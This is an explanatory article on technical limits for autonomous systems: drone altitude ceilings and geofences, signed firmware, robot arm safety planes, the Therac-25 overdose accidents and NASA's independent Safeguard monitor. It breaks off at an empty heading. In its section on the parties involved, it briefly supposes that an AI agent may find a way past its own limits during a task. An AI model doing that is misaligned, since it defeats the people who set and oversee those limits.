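# Hardware and software limits on autonomous systems, and who can remove them

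## What an operating limit is and where it can be enforced

An operating limit restricts who can use a system, or where, when or how they can use it, and is enforced by technical means rather than by a rule alone. Examples include the speed governor on a lorry, the code that stops a small drone from climbing past a set height, and a list of the only web addresses that an AI agent can reach. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. A limit can be built into the physical device, its software, or a remote service that the device needs to work, and its location largely determines who can remove it.

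Unlike an operating limit, a law does not physically prevent a drone from flying too high. ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens Drone Airspace Enforcement* (2026) reports that police in Shaoyang County, in the Chinese province of Hunan, fined a pilot 3,000 yuan (about $418) for flying a drone to 500 metres, where the law permits unapproved flights only up to 120. Such a law can be enforced only if someone notices the breach, and it works best on people who expect to get caught. An operating limit would have stopped the climb at 120 metres without any police involvement. It would also have stopped a pilot who had air traffic control's approval to go higher, unless somebody had built in a way to lift it.

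A contract term binds only the people who sign it, so it covers fewer people than a law. If a rental firm writes "not above 120 metres" into its agreement and a customer breaks that limit, the firm can keep the deposit or sue.

Warnings are easy to confuse with limits because both appear on the same screen. In the forum thread *Max Altitude slider on DJI Fly app goes to 1640ft(500m)?*, the user ylr quotes the message that the Chinese drone maker DJI's flight app displays when a pilot drags the height setting past 120 metres. The message ends with the notice that "you bear full responsibility for the resulting impact", but the slider still goes up to 500 metres. The European Union's consolidated product rules for drones (EUR-Lex, 2025) treat the warning and the barrier as separate functions. Drones in the middle classes must alert the pilot to a likely breach of restricted airspace, but a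 function that keeps the drone out is optional. A manufacturer that fits one must make sure that it does not endanger the flight and that the pilot can see when it has intervened.

### The parties

The manufacturer designs the system and normally writes its software. The owner buys it, and the operator runs it. The owner and operator may be different people. The pilot in Hunan, who was measuring a mountain for a client, was the operator whoever owned the drone. European rules also distinguish the operator, whose registration number the drone broadcasts, from the remote pilot at the controls, but the two usually have the same access when it comes to lifting a limit.

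The regulator writes the rules and can order a product off the market, but ordinarily has no access to the device itself. An outside attacker has no right of access and has to get it by theft, by deception or through a technical flaw. The last party is the controlled system itself. It can be left out for drones, because a drone does not look for ways past its own altitude limit. It has to be included for an AI agent that writes and runs programs, because the agent may come across a way past its limits while doing its task.

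A limit has to be assessed separately for each party that might try to remove it. A password on the flight app may stop a thief from raising the altitude ceiling, but it won't stop the operator who chose the password.

### The parts

A drone, a thermostat and a factory robot all work in a loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the parts: sensors take measurements, a controller compares them with target values and works out a response, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

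On a typical small drone, a pressure sensor and a satellite receiver measure the height, an onboard computer is the controller, and the motors are the actuators. To enforce a height limit of 120 metres, the controller compares the measured height with a stored figure and stops passing on the pilot's command to climb when the drone reaches it. This works only if the measurement is right, the stored figure is 120, the program makes the comparison, and the motors take commands from no other source.

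What a limit restricts also depends on what the controller can measure. From air pressure, a controller can work out how far the drone has risen since take-off, but not how far it is above the ground. The European ceiling for the lightest class of drone is measured from the take-off point, while the operating rule that binds the pilot, as DJI summarises it for customers, is measured from ground level. In an example from Wiebe de Jager of the site DroneWatch, reported by DroneXL (2023), a pilot who launches from a valley to fly up a cliff face reaches the ceiling at 120 metres, even though the rock is right beside the drone. A pilot who launches from the clifftop and flies out over the valley can be several hundred metres above the ground without reaching the limit. A working, unmodified limit can therefore be stricter than the law in one place and laxer in another.

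The program that makes the comparison is usually firmware. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power goes off. Firmware never changes in many devices, but a drone's changes fairly often through updates, which are files from the manufacturer that replace the old program with a new one. Firmware also comes with data that the program reads, such as settings, and TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* stresses that both need protection. If a manufacturer protects the program but leaves the figure 120 in a settings file that anyone can edit, anyone can change the limit without altering the program.

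Anyone able to load a doctored update could rewrite the limit, and digital signatures exist to prevent that. Signing uses a pair of long numbers called cryptographic keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, a short string of data, from the update file. The device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. If a single character of the file changes, the check fails and the device rejects the update. *Signed Capsule Update*, a technical guide to this procedure for computer firmware, lists the manufacturer as the supplier of both the checking code and the database of accepted signatures, so the manufacturer decides whose software the device will run. A valid signature is good evidence of who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file still sets the ceiling at 120 metres.

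### One limit in five places

A limit such as "this drone may not fly above 120 metres" can be enforced in hardware, meaning that the physical construction of the device or its connections maintains the limit whatever the software does. A 120-metre tether would do this. The European rules sort small drones into classes, from C0 for those under 250 grams to C6, and require a tethered drone in class C2 or C3 to have a tether shorter than 50 metres. If the aircraft is heavier than air, the tether must also bear ten times its maximum weight. A faulty update or stolen password cannot lengthen a tether. Changing the limit takes physical access and either a longer line or a cutting tool. The operator normally has that access and can buy the line or tool, so a tether prevents people from removing the limit remotely but does very little to stop someone standing next to the drone.

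A free-flying drone has no good physical equivalent. Air at 120 metres is only about one per cent thinner than at ground level, so propellers that can lift a drone off the ground can also lift it past 120 metres. In practice, the height limit ends up in software.

A software limit is enforced by a program that checks a condition and stops the system from going further. DJI's Mini 4 Pro had such a limit in its firmware. *Drone Info*, a listing by the European aviation safety agency (EASA), gives the drone's class mark as C0, and a C0 drone must not be able to rise more than 120 metres above its take-off point. The manufacturer can change a firmware limit by issuing an update. DJI's update of 28 September 2023 let owners set the ceiling as high as 500 metres, and on 26 October DJI restored the 120-metre limit. DroneXL's *Understanding the DJI Mini 4 Pro's Altitude Restrictions* (2023) attributed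 the episode to a software glitch, while an earlier report on the same site had presented the update as DJI's response to buyers' complaints. In either case, DJI removed and restored the limit on drones it had already sold, through updates that owners installed.

Owners who had bought a DJI Mini 4 Pro before 2024 could apply to have its height limit raised to 500 metres by removing the drone's C0 label and sending photographic proof through a DJI portal. To change the limit, an outside attacker would need the manufacturer's private key or a flaw in the signature check. Regulators have to work through the manufacturer, and national authorities can demand a correction, a withdrawal from sale or a recall. The amount of scrutiny before sale depends on the drone's class. For a C0 drone, the manufacturer can declare on its sole responsibility that the product complies. If a notified body (an independent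 examiner designated by a member state) has certified the design, it must also approve later modifications that may affect compliance. In its conformity declaration for another model, the Mavic 4 Pro, DJI undertakes to verify that every new software version still meets the rules.

The operator's app is also software, but the operator controls it. One customer of UgCS, a flight-planning program, complained that he still could not plan a route above 120 metres after paying for a licence. SPH Engineering's *Maximum Flight Altitude is Limited* answers that the maximum is a value in the aircraft's profile, which the customer can edit. Anyone who can open the app can change such a limit with a few keystrokes, but it still helps prevent planning mistakes.

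When an app and a drone's firmware both set a limit, the lower one applies. A support reply from Dronelink, another flight app, explained that DJI drones store their maximum height on board and that apps can set it only up to 500 metres. A user commented below the reply that his drone had stopped at 197 feet, although the maximum he found in DJI's own app was 400 feet, and he couldn't tell why.

European law deliberately divides responsibility for some limits between the manufacturer, who must supply the limiter, and the operator, who decides what it limits. A drone in classes C1 to C3 may have a height limiter whose value the pilot selects, provided that the pilot can see the drone's height during flight. DroneXL's *DJI Unveils C1 Upgrade for Mini 4 Pro and Mini 3 Drones* (2024) reported that DJI offered Mini 4 Pro owners a change from class C0 to C1, which removed the fixed height ceiling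 and added duties such as Remote ID, the broadcast of the drone's identity and position. The operator also sets the operating limit in class C6, for which CAA's *PART 17*, from the British aviation regulator's rulebook, requires a means of keeping the drone within a volume of air that the operator has programmed.

A service-enforced limit is applied by a network or remote service that the device cannot work without. China has gone furthest with such limits. A mandatory standard in effect since 1 May 2026 requires civil drones to be inoperable before activation and after deactivation, according to China Daily's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024) already told developers that newly bought aircraft in mainland China would not take off normally until the government's platform had passed the owner's real-name registration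 to the aircraft. These limits control who can fly. India planned a system that could also limit height. Under "no permission, no take off", as International Airport Review described it, flights would need permission from a national platform called Digital Sky, and the terms of that permission could include a 120-metre ceiling. As the law firm Nishith Desai Associates reads them, the Drone Rules of 2021 left this system as something the government may require later.

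When a remote service enforces a limit on drones, whoever runs the service can change the limit for every drone at once by editing a database, while a drone's operator can only apply for a change. An attacker has to break into the service or forge its replies. But the limit also depends on the drone's own firmware requesting permission and waiting for the answer, so anyone who manages to replace the firmware can remove the limit from that drone.

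The fifth place is a rule backed by a penalty, as in Hunan, which is not an operating limit by the definition above. A legislature or regulator can amend the rule, and an authority can grant an exception for a single flight. An operator needs no special means to break it. However, the rule still applies after the technical limits are removed. DJI reminds customers that 120 metres above ground remains the general legal maximum whatever class their drone belongs to.

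### How a limit stops binding

A limit can fail in at least seven ordinary ways. Several involve no tampering, so protection against tampering does not help with them.

- Somebody switches a setting off. A parent disables the bedtime lock on a child's tablet for the holidays and forgets to turn it on again.
- Somebody with the authority grants an unlock. A mobile carrier frees a phone for use on other networks once the customer has paid for it.
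- Somebody changes the software. A phone's owner replaces the manufacturer's operating system with one that accepts apps from any source.
- Somebody alters a part. A garage takes the restrictor out of a moped, whose papers go on showing the old top speed.
- The limit receives wrong or missing data. A thermostat in a cold draught keeps heating a room that is already past the set temperature. European rules provide for the same trouble in drones: in classes C1 to C3 the pilot must get an alert when positioning is too poor for the airspace warnings to work.
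- The manufacturer withdraws the limit. In January 2025 DJI (2025) turned the no-fly zones of its American geofence (a boundary on a map that the drone compares with its own position) into warnings, and it was free to do so because, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) noted, it had introduced the geofence voluntarily.
- The user buys a device without it. A hobbyist who finds the ceiling on a C0 drone a nuisance can choose a C4 model, built for flying by hand with almost no automation, for which the European product rules require no height limiter at all.

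## Choosing between hardware and software for a limit

The choice starts with one sentence that describes the harm that must never happen, without specifying how to prevent it. An example is "The arm must not enter the walkway while somebody could be standing there." "The arm needs a software limit on its reach" is not usable because its writer has already chosen a solution and has no stated requirement to check it against.

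The next step is to list who and what the limit has to hold against. A careless operator has ordinary access and doesn't want to get around the limit, but mistypes numbers and forgets to switch things back on. A determined operator wants the limit gone and has tools, passwords and time to use them unobserved. An outsider has to gain access first. A software fault requires no access or motive, and it can be in the program that checks the limit.

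This list rules out many of the options. If it includes a software fault, some part of the limit has to work without the software that might fail. If it includes a determined operator, somebody else has to hold the means of removal, which rules out both a bolt the operator can undo and a setting the operator can edit. Careless operators are easier to guard against, because nearly any limit will do if nobody has to remember to turn it on. The designer then compares the remaining options on precision, ease of correction, failure modes, cost, ease of inspection and how hard they are to remove.

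### A robot arm beside a walkway

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025, ISO 10218-1) lists four ways to limit the motion of an industrial robot arm, such as one that works next to a walkway: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic. A mechanical limit can be as simple as a steel block bolted to the robot's base, which stops the turning joint when a lug on the joint hits it. An electro-mechanical limit uses a switch that cuts the power when the joint reaches it. A software-based limit is a stored boundary that the controller enforces, and a dynamic limit changes while the robot works.

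The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that can share a workspace with people, describes software-based limits. The customer can set upper and lower limits for each joint and up to eight safety planes, which are flat boundaries around the permitted workspace. If the arm exceeds a limit, the controller cuts power to the motors, either at once or after a controlled halt. These limits are safety-rated, meaning the manufacturer has built and tested them to keep the chance of a dangerous accidental failure below a stated figure.

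Software limits are usually far more precise than hardware ones. Suppose the arm reaches 1.3 metres with its tool and stands 1 metre from the edge of the walkway. At full stretch it crosses the edge whenever it points within about 40 degrees of straight towards the walkway (the cosine of 40 degrees is roughly 1 divided by 1.3). Two bolted stops on the base joint would therefore have to close off a wedge of about 80 degrees. Seen from above, the wedge covers 1.17 square metres, of which only 0.34 lie in the walkway. The robot loses the use of the other 0.83 square metres, even though entering them would be harmless, and has to go the long way round to get from one side of the wedge to the other.

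A safety plane along the edge of the walkway gives up much less, but it needs a margin because the arm keeps moving briefly after the controller triggers a stop. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds travels another 15 centimetres. The engineer has to set the plane back by at least that much or slow the arm near it. Universal Robots lets customers cap the stopping time and distance, which keeps the margin predictable.

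If the employer later moves the walkway, correcting the plane takes a few minutes at the control panel, while correcting the stops means halting the robot, unbolting the blocks and finding holes in the right places. Unlike bolted stops, the software can also hold two sets of values, which Universal Robots calls Normal and Reduced, and switch between them on a signal from outside the robot, for instance from a laser scanner that has detected a person. The drawback is that it's just as easy to enter a bad value at the panel as a good one.

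The two limits also fail in different ways. A bolt can work loose or crack, and a fitter can put the block back in the wrong hole, but these faults are all visible. A software limit depends on the joint sensors, the program and the data someone entered. That data includes the position of the tool's working point, which ISO defines relative to the mounting surface at the end of the arm. If a technician fits a tool 10 centimetres longer and doesn't enter the change, its tip can pass the plane by up to 10 centimetres without the controller detecting an error.

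The bolted stops don't prevent this error either, because whoever positioned them assumed a reach of 1.3 metres. With the longer tool, the arm can enter the walkway by about 8 centimetres at the edge of the wedge. Having both kinds of limit doesn't protect against an error that both designs share. Mounting the robot on a rail causes the same problem on a larger scale, since the stops and the joint limits both move with the base. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that manufacturers now have to tell installers how to handle such cases, for example how to use the robot's own safety functions to limit an added axis.

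A steel block is cheap to make, but someone has to fit one to every robot, and the lost floor space can cost more than the steel. Most of the cost of a safety-rated software limit comes before the sale, from development and certification. After that, the customer pays for an engineer's time to add each further boundary. The manufacturer pays again when the rules change. Universal Robots' current arms are certified to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, which named four safety functions. The company counts fifteen in the 2025 edition and is aiming for certification to it by January 2027.

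A bolted block is easier to inspect than a software boundary. A safety officer with no training in robotics can see that the block is there, tug at it, and watch the arm stop against it at low speed. The officer can test a software boundary in much the same way and compare the settings on the panel with the written record. But the test covers only the settings in force that day, and nothing on the outside of the robot changes if somebody alters them later. The customer also has to rely on the certifier, in this case the German testing body TÜV Rheinland, to check the underlying program.

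### Performance Level d

TÜV Rheinland has certified the safety functions of Universal Robots' arms to Performance Level d. This grade comes from another standard, ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. The grades run from a to e, with e the most reliable. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is at least 1 in 10 million and below 1 in 1 million for each hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the safety function from acting when needed. A fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count.

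One thousand robots running all year, or 8,760 hours each, accumulate 8.76 million robot-hours. A rate below 1 in 1 million per hour allows fewer than about 9 dangerous failures in that time, and the better end of the grade allows about one. The allowance applies to each safety function separately, so a site that relies on a safety plane, a speed limit and an emergency stop has three allowances. For a failure to cause an accident, the arm would also have to head for the walkway before anyone noticed the fault, while somebody was standing there.

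Universal Robots reaches the grade with two independent channels that monitor each other, so no single fault can disable the function. ISO 13849-1 classifies this arrangement as Category 3. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 usually requires only level b for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, but the great majority of robots must still meet the higher requirements.

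The hourly figure doesn't include deliberate removal. Engineers calculate the figure from how often parts fail, what share of faults the system's self-tests detect, and how likely a single cause is to disable both channels. A supervisor who has the password and moves the safety plane half a metre into the walkway has caused no failure in this sense, because both channels still work and enforce the same wrong boundary. If supervisors did this to 20 of the 1,000 robots in a year, that would be more than twice the ceiling for accidental failures, and all 20 robots would still be at level d.

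Universal Robots states in its documentation that nobody can disable the fundamental safety of its arms around people, but that customers can configure, deactivate or mute certain safety functions within what the standards permit. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee and, unlike the old edition, requires a security assessment. If the assessment finds that a cyber threat could endanger people, the manufacturer must provide means to prevent unauthorised access to the robot's hardware, software and configuration data. This helps against outsiders, but it doesn't stop a supervisor who has the password, since that access is authorised.

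The hourly figure also excludes programming mistakes. A program doesn't wear out, so it has no breakdown rate like a relay's. Its mistakes are present from the first day and recur whenever the conditions that trigger them do. ISO 13849-1 addresses them with rules for specifying, writing and testing the software, and the effectiveness of those rules depends on how well people do that work.

### The Therac-25 accidents

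The best-documented case of a manufacturer replacing hardware limits with software is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven hospitals and clinics had one, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from court papers, letters and regulators' files.

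The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Electron treatment used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, aimed at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter behind the target evened out the dose. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, in which there should have been no beam. The necessary limit is easy to state: the strong beam must not come on unless the X-ray equipment is in place.

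The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent electrical circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that kept the rest of the machine operating safely. An interlock prevents one action, here switching on the beam, until some other condition is met. The Therac-20 had this hardware because it was an older design to which its makers had added a computer for convenience, and it could run without the computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to confirm that the turntable was in the right position, but in the Therac-25 a program checked the position by reading three small switches.

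Two of the accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, went back up to correct it and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds. Meanwhile, the software was setting a series of magnets, and it checked for corrections only while setting the first one. One part of the program therefore turned the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. As far as Leveson and Turner could establish, no part of the software compared the two.

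The software also didn't detect the overdose afterwards, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose and they gave a low reading. At the first accident, the screen showed an apparent underdose and "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. Both patients died of their injuries.

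The January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, came from a different mistake. While the operator was setting up the machine, the program ran the same routine hundreds of times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero and the turntable was still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died that April from complications related to the overdose.

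The most telling evidence comes from the Therac-20, which hurt nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then hardly at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented with the students' unorthodox ways of editing and traced the blown fuses to the same software error. AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the error that killed two people in Texas only blew fuses in Chicago. The two machines differed in other ways too, but accident research rarely gets closer to a controlled comparison.

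It also shows a weakness of hardware protection. The circuits worked so well that nobody looked for the error they masked, and AECL carried that error over into a machine without them. Anyone who keeps a hardware stop behind a software limit should therefore record each time the arm hits the stop and find out why.

AECL's risk estimates made matters worse. Its March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. Yet it gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode as 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed this made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that December, more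 than a year before the fatal accident there, hospital staff ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because of that claim. Leveson and Turner object that such analyses omit factors that are hard to quantify, in this case software, even when those factors matter more than everything included.

A software limit is easy to correct only if the correction reaches the machine, and AECL's corrections came slowly. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock on the turntable, which AECL didn't install at the time. Its first remedy after Tyler was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and hold the switch open with insulating tape. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, AECL announced a hardware interlock for the turntable, a separate position sensor and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive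 pulse. A week later, the US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective and told AECL that a hardware interlock on the turntable appeared necessary. An AECL manager conceded that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the last accident, but nobody had installed them nine months later.

Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that safety should never depend on software alone. They thought fixing the known errors one by one would not have been enough, because "There is always another software bug." They also faulted AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its thin documentation and a user interface that made mistakes easy. The hardware also had a flaw. The pin that locked the turntable could extend while the turntable was well out of position, which gave the computer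 a false reading.

How far the lesson applies to a modern robot is debatable. One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, with little documentation and little testing of the program by itself. Defenders of software limits can fairly argue that a certified two-channel controller is very different. Their argument is strong for broken components but weaker for programming mistakes, because a second channel catches a mistake only if its designers didn't make the same one. Leveson returned to the case in 2017 and wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup can fail together with the program it is meant to back up.

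### Bolts and signed firmware

Some hardware limits can be removed, although people often say that only software limits can. The mechanical stop is bolted on so that customers can move it to suit their workspace, which means an operator with a spanner can take it off in minutes without a password or anyone's permission. As with a drone's tether, though, nobody can remove it remotely, and the empty bolt holes show that it has been removed.

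An operator without the manufacturer's private key can remove a limit in signed firmware only by finding a flaw in the signature check or replacing the controller. Both take much more skill or money than undoing a bolt. The manufacturer can still lift the limit with an update, as DJI did with the Mini 4 Pro's height ceiling. Signing doesn't protect a safety plane, because the customer enters it as a setting, so a robot can run genuine firmware with its boundary in the wrong place.

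| The limit has to hold against | Bolted stop | Boundary in the robot's settings | Limit fixed in signed firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless operator | Holds, unless someone refits the block in the wrong hole | Holds if a password protects the settings | Holds |
| A determined operator | Fails within minutes, but leaves visible traces | Fails if the operator has the password | Holds until the operator finds a flaw or replaces the controller |
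| An outsider on the network | Holds | Depends on the password and the network | Holds unless the outsider gets the manufacturer's key or finds a flaw |
| A software fault | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |

For the arm beside the walkway, an employer who worries about carelessness and software faults, and who can spare the 0.83 square metres, should bolt on the stops. One who needs that space can use the safety plane and put a fence along the edge of the walkway, strong enough to stop the arm. Like the stops, the fence is not controlled by software. An employer who is worried about a shift supervisor under pressure to speed up production has to keep the password from the supervisor and have somebody else check the bolts.

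## Setting a geographic limit on a drone

A safety plane works for a robot arm because the arm's base doesn't move, so the controller can calculate the tool's position from the joint angles. A drone has no fixed base, so a geofence depends on a current map, a position fix several times a second, and braking that begins early enough to stop the drone before it reaches the boundary.

### From the map to the motors

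National authorities decide where drones may not fly, or may fly only under certain conditions, and publish these zones as data files. The files list each zone's corner points in latitude and longitude, its floor and ceiling, and the times and conditions that apply. Manufacturers or map suppliers convert the files into a format the drones can read.

The map then has to reach the drone and stay current. Typically the flight app downloads the latest version when it has an internet connection and passes it to the aircraft before take-off. European law makes the operator partly responsible for this. *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020), an annex to the EU's operating rules, requires class C1 drones in subcategory A1 to fly with an "active and updated" geo-awareness function, which tells the pilot about restricted zones. Subcategory A1 allows light drones to fly closest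 to people.

In flight, the drone's satellite receiver computes its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. In open country, the position is usually accurate to within a few metres. Tall buildings reflect the signals and make it less accurate.

Next, a program compares the position with the map. Commonly, it draws an imaginary line outwards from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the edge of the zone. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The program also works out the distance to the nearest edge and uses the drone's speed and direction to calculate how soon the drone will reach it.

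The designer has to choose how the drone responds to the limit. A warning leaves the decision to the pilot, which suits pilots who have permission to enter but doesn't stop those who ignore the warning. Refusing take-off is the safest response because the drone is still on the ground, but it only helps when the flight would start inside the zone. A multirotor can hover at the edge until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone can't hover and needs room to turn. A drone that returns home automatically may fly in a straight line, which can take it through a second zone or into a hill. Cutting the power works on any drone, but makes it fall on whatever is below. That is hard to justify on a consumer drone under the European condition that a keep-out function must not endanger the flight.

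### The safety margin

Like the robot arm's safety plane, a geofence needs a margin for stopping. It is the distance the drone covers before braking takes effect, plus the braking distance, plus the possible error in its position:

margin = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the boundary, t the delay, a the deceleration and e the position error. A drone flying straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², travels 15 metres before it starts to slow down and another 28 while braking. With a position error of 5 metres, it may also be that much closer to the boundary than its receiver indicates, so the margin is 48 metres. At 30 metres per second, the distance covered during the delay doubles to 30 metres and the braking distance quadruples to about 113, so the margin roughly triples, to about 148 metres.

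Both figures assume still air. The speed in the formula is speed over the ground, so a drone that flies at 15 metres per second through the air with a 10-metre-per-second tailwind approaches the boundary at 25 metres per second. The tailwind also weakens the braking, because a multirotor slows down by leaning backwards, and part of its backward thrust now has to counter the wind. If the deceleration drops from 4 to 3 m/s², the margin needed at 25 metres per second is 134 metres, nearly three times the figure for calm air. If the wind is faster than the drone's top speed, it can blow the drone into the zone whatever the margin.

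Losing the satellite signal first delays the drone's response. If the receiver keeps reporting its last good position and the program takes 3 seconds to detect the loss, the drone flies another 45 metres towards the boundary, and the margin becomes 93 metres. After that, the drone can estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but the error grows with the square of the time. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² makes the estimate wrong by 5 metres after 10 seconds, 45 metres after 30 seconds and 180 metres after a minute. Hovering is also unreliable, because many drones use the satellite signal to hold their position. A drone drifting with an 8 m/s wind moves 160 metres in 20 seconds. A downward-facing camera can help hold it still, but mainly near the ground and in good light.

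| Situation | Before braking | Braking or falling | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, still air | 15 m | 28 m | 5 m | 48 m |
| 30 m/s, still air | 30 m | 113 m | 5 m | 148 m |
| 15 m/s plus 10 m/s tailwind, braking at 4 m/s² | 25 m | 78 m | 5 m | 108 m |
| The same, braking at 3 m/s² | 25 m | 104 m | 5 m | 134 m |
| 15 m/s, 3 seconds to notice a lost signal | 60 m | 28 m | 5 m | 93 m |
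| 15 m/s, power cut at a height of 120 m | 15 m | 74 m | 5 m | 94 m |

The margin takes up airspace where the drone could otherwise fly legally. Around a circular zone with a radius of 500 metres, a 48-metre margin increases the closed area by 20 per cent, and a 148-metre margin by 68 per cent. The loss is greater when the drone has to stay inside a boundary. In a square field 200 metres across, a 48-metre margin on each side leaves 27 per cent of the area to fly in, and a fixed margin of 148 metres leaves none.

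A better design recalculates the margin from the drone's current speed. By the same formula, a pilot who slows to 7.6 metres per second can come within 20 metres of the edge in still air, and so can still inspect a roof next to a restricted site. However, the limit then depends on an accurate measurement of speed as well as position.

### NASA's Safeguard

Most geofences are part of the autopilot, the onboard program that steadies and steers the drone. Building the geofence into the autopilot adds no weight and allows a gentle response, since the autopilot already controls the motors. But the geofence then depends on the same receiver, processor and program that fly the drone. If the receiver places the drone 200 metres west of its true position, both the autopilot and the geofence use the wrong position. If the processor freezes, the drone may fly away out of control with no working geofence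 to stop it.

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built a separate unit, Safeguard, to deal with this. Dill, Young and Hayhurst describe it in *SAFEGUARD* as a safety net that monitors and enforces rules set before the flight. The rules can set areas to stay inside or out of, and limits on speed and altitude. The unit works independently of the drone's autopilot and needs no data from it or from a radio link during the flight. The design adds another source of position for flights where GPS alone is not dependable enough.

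Langley's engineers also limited the unit to a few functions so that they could verify it against the standards for spacecraft and crewed aircraft. A full autopilot does much more, so it is harder to verify. An operator can therefore keep using a cheap, uncertified autopilot as long as the small unit beside it is trustworthy.

Safeguard has two outputs. The first warns of a predicted violation so the autopilot can try to avoid it, and the second can end the flight. NASA lists the responses in order of severity: the drone stops and finds another route, makes an emergency landing or, as a last resort, loses power completely.

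Cutting the power needs a separate margin, because a falling drone keeps moving forwards. If air resistance is ignored, a fall from 120 metres takes about 5 seconds, and a drone travelling at 15 metres per second moves 74 metres forwards in that time. With the delay and the position error added, the unit has to cut the power 94 metres from the zone. The autopilot should try to stop the drone first, which takes another 48 metres. With a fixed line for each response, the autopilot has to act about 142 metres out, three times as far as with the autopilot alone. Flying lower reduces the margin considerably, because a drone falling from 50 metres lands in only 3.2 seconds and travels 48 metres.

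The design must also specify what happens if the unit loses power. If the motors stop, a loose connector can bring down an otherwise working drone. If they keep running, the drone can fly past its geographic limit, and the pilot may not know that the unit has failed. A sensible compromise is to prevent take-off without a working unit and, if the unit fails in flight, to alert the pilot and land.

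Later NASA work extends the idea to hazards other than crossing a boundary. Ancel (2024) describes a highly assured monitor that watches an off-the-shelf system and intervenes when the risk passes a set threshold. The hazards include loss of navigation, loss of the control link, loss of control of the aircraft and flying too close to an obstacle. The monitor tracks which autopilot flight modes are available, ranks the options and triggers a manoeuvre, either automatically or through the pilot. This is much less likely to damage the drone than cutting its power. However, the autopilot must still be able to carry out the manoeuvre, so the monitor can't fully replace a direct power cut if the autopilot has frozen.

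### When European rules call for independence

European rules don't require a second unit for ordinary consumer flights, where even the keep-out function is optional. Independence starts to matter in the specific category, which covers riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight. Operators in this category commonly use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to show that a flight is safe enough. EASA added the latest version, SORA 2.5, to its guidance with a decision published on 29 September 2025.

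SORA starts from an approved block of airspace, the operational volume, with a buffer around it. Keeping the drone inside is called containment, and how reliable it must be depends on what the drone could stray into. Straying over a crowd or into an airport's approach path is more serious than straying into an empty field. Version 2.5 bases the ground risk on numerical population density. It also changed how the neighbouring airspace affects the precautions an operator must take, according to Drones' *Guidance for drone pilots* (2026).

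At the stricter containment levels, no single failure in the drone or in an outside system supporting the flight should carry the drone beyond the buffer. A geofence inside the autopilot can't meet that condition by itself, since one frozen processor can both send the drone off course and disable the check. A separate unit can meet it, but only if it is independent of the autopilot. Two units that share a battery, a satellite antenna or a GPS signal can fail together. The method doesn't specifically require a box like Safeguard. A tether short enough to keep a hovering drone inside the buffer could also work.

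The operator can also set the wrong volume before the drone takes off, and even a perfect containment system will then hold the drone to the wrong boundary. Under an EU regulation published in July 2026, planning a flight in a volume that exceeds the authorised limits is itself a safety event that must be reported, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026).

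### Testing a geofence

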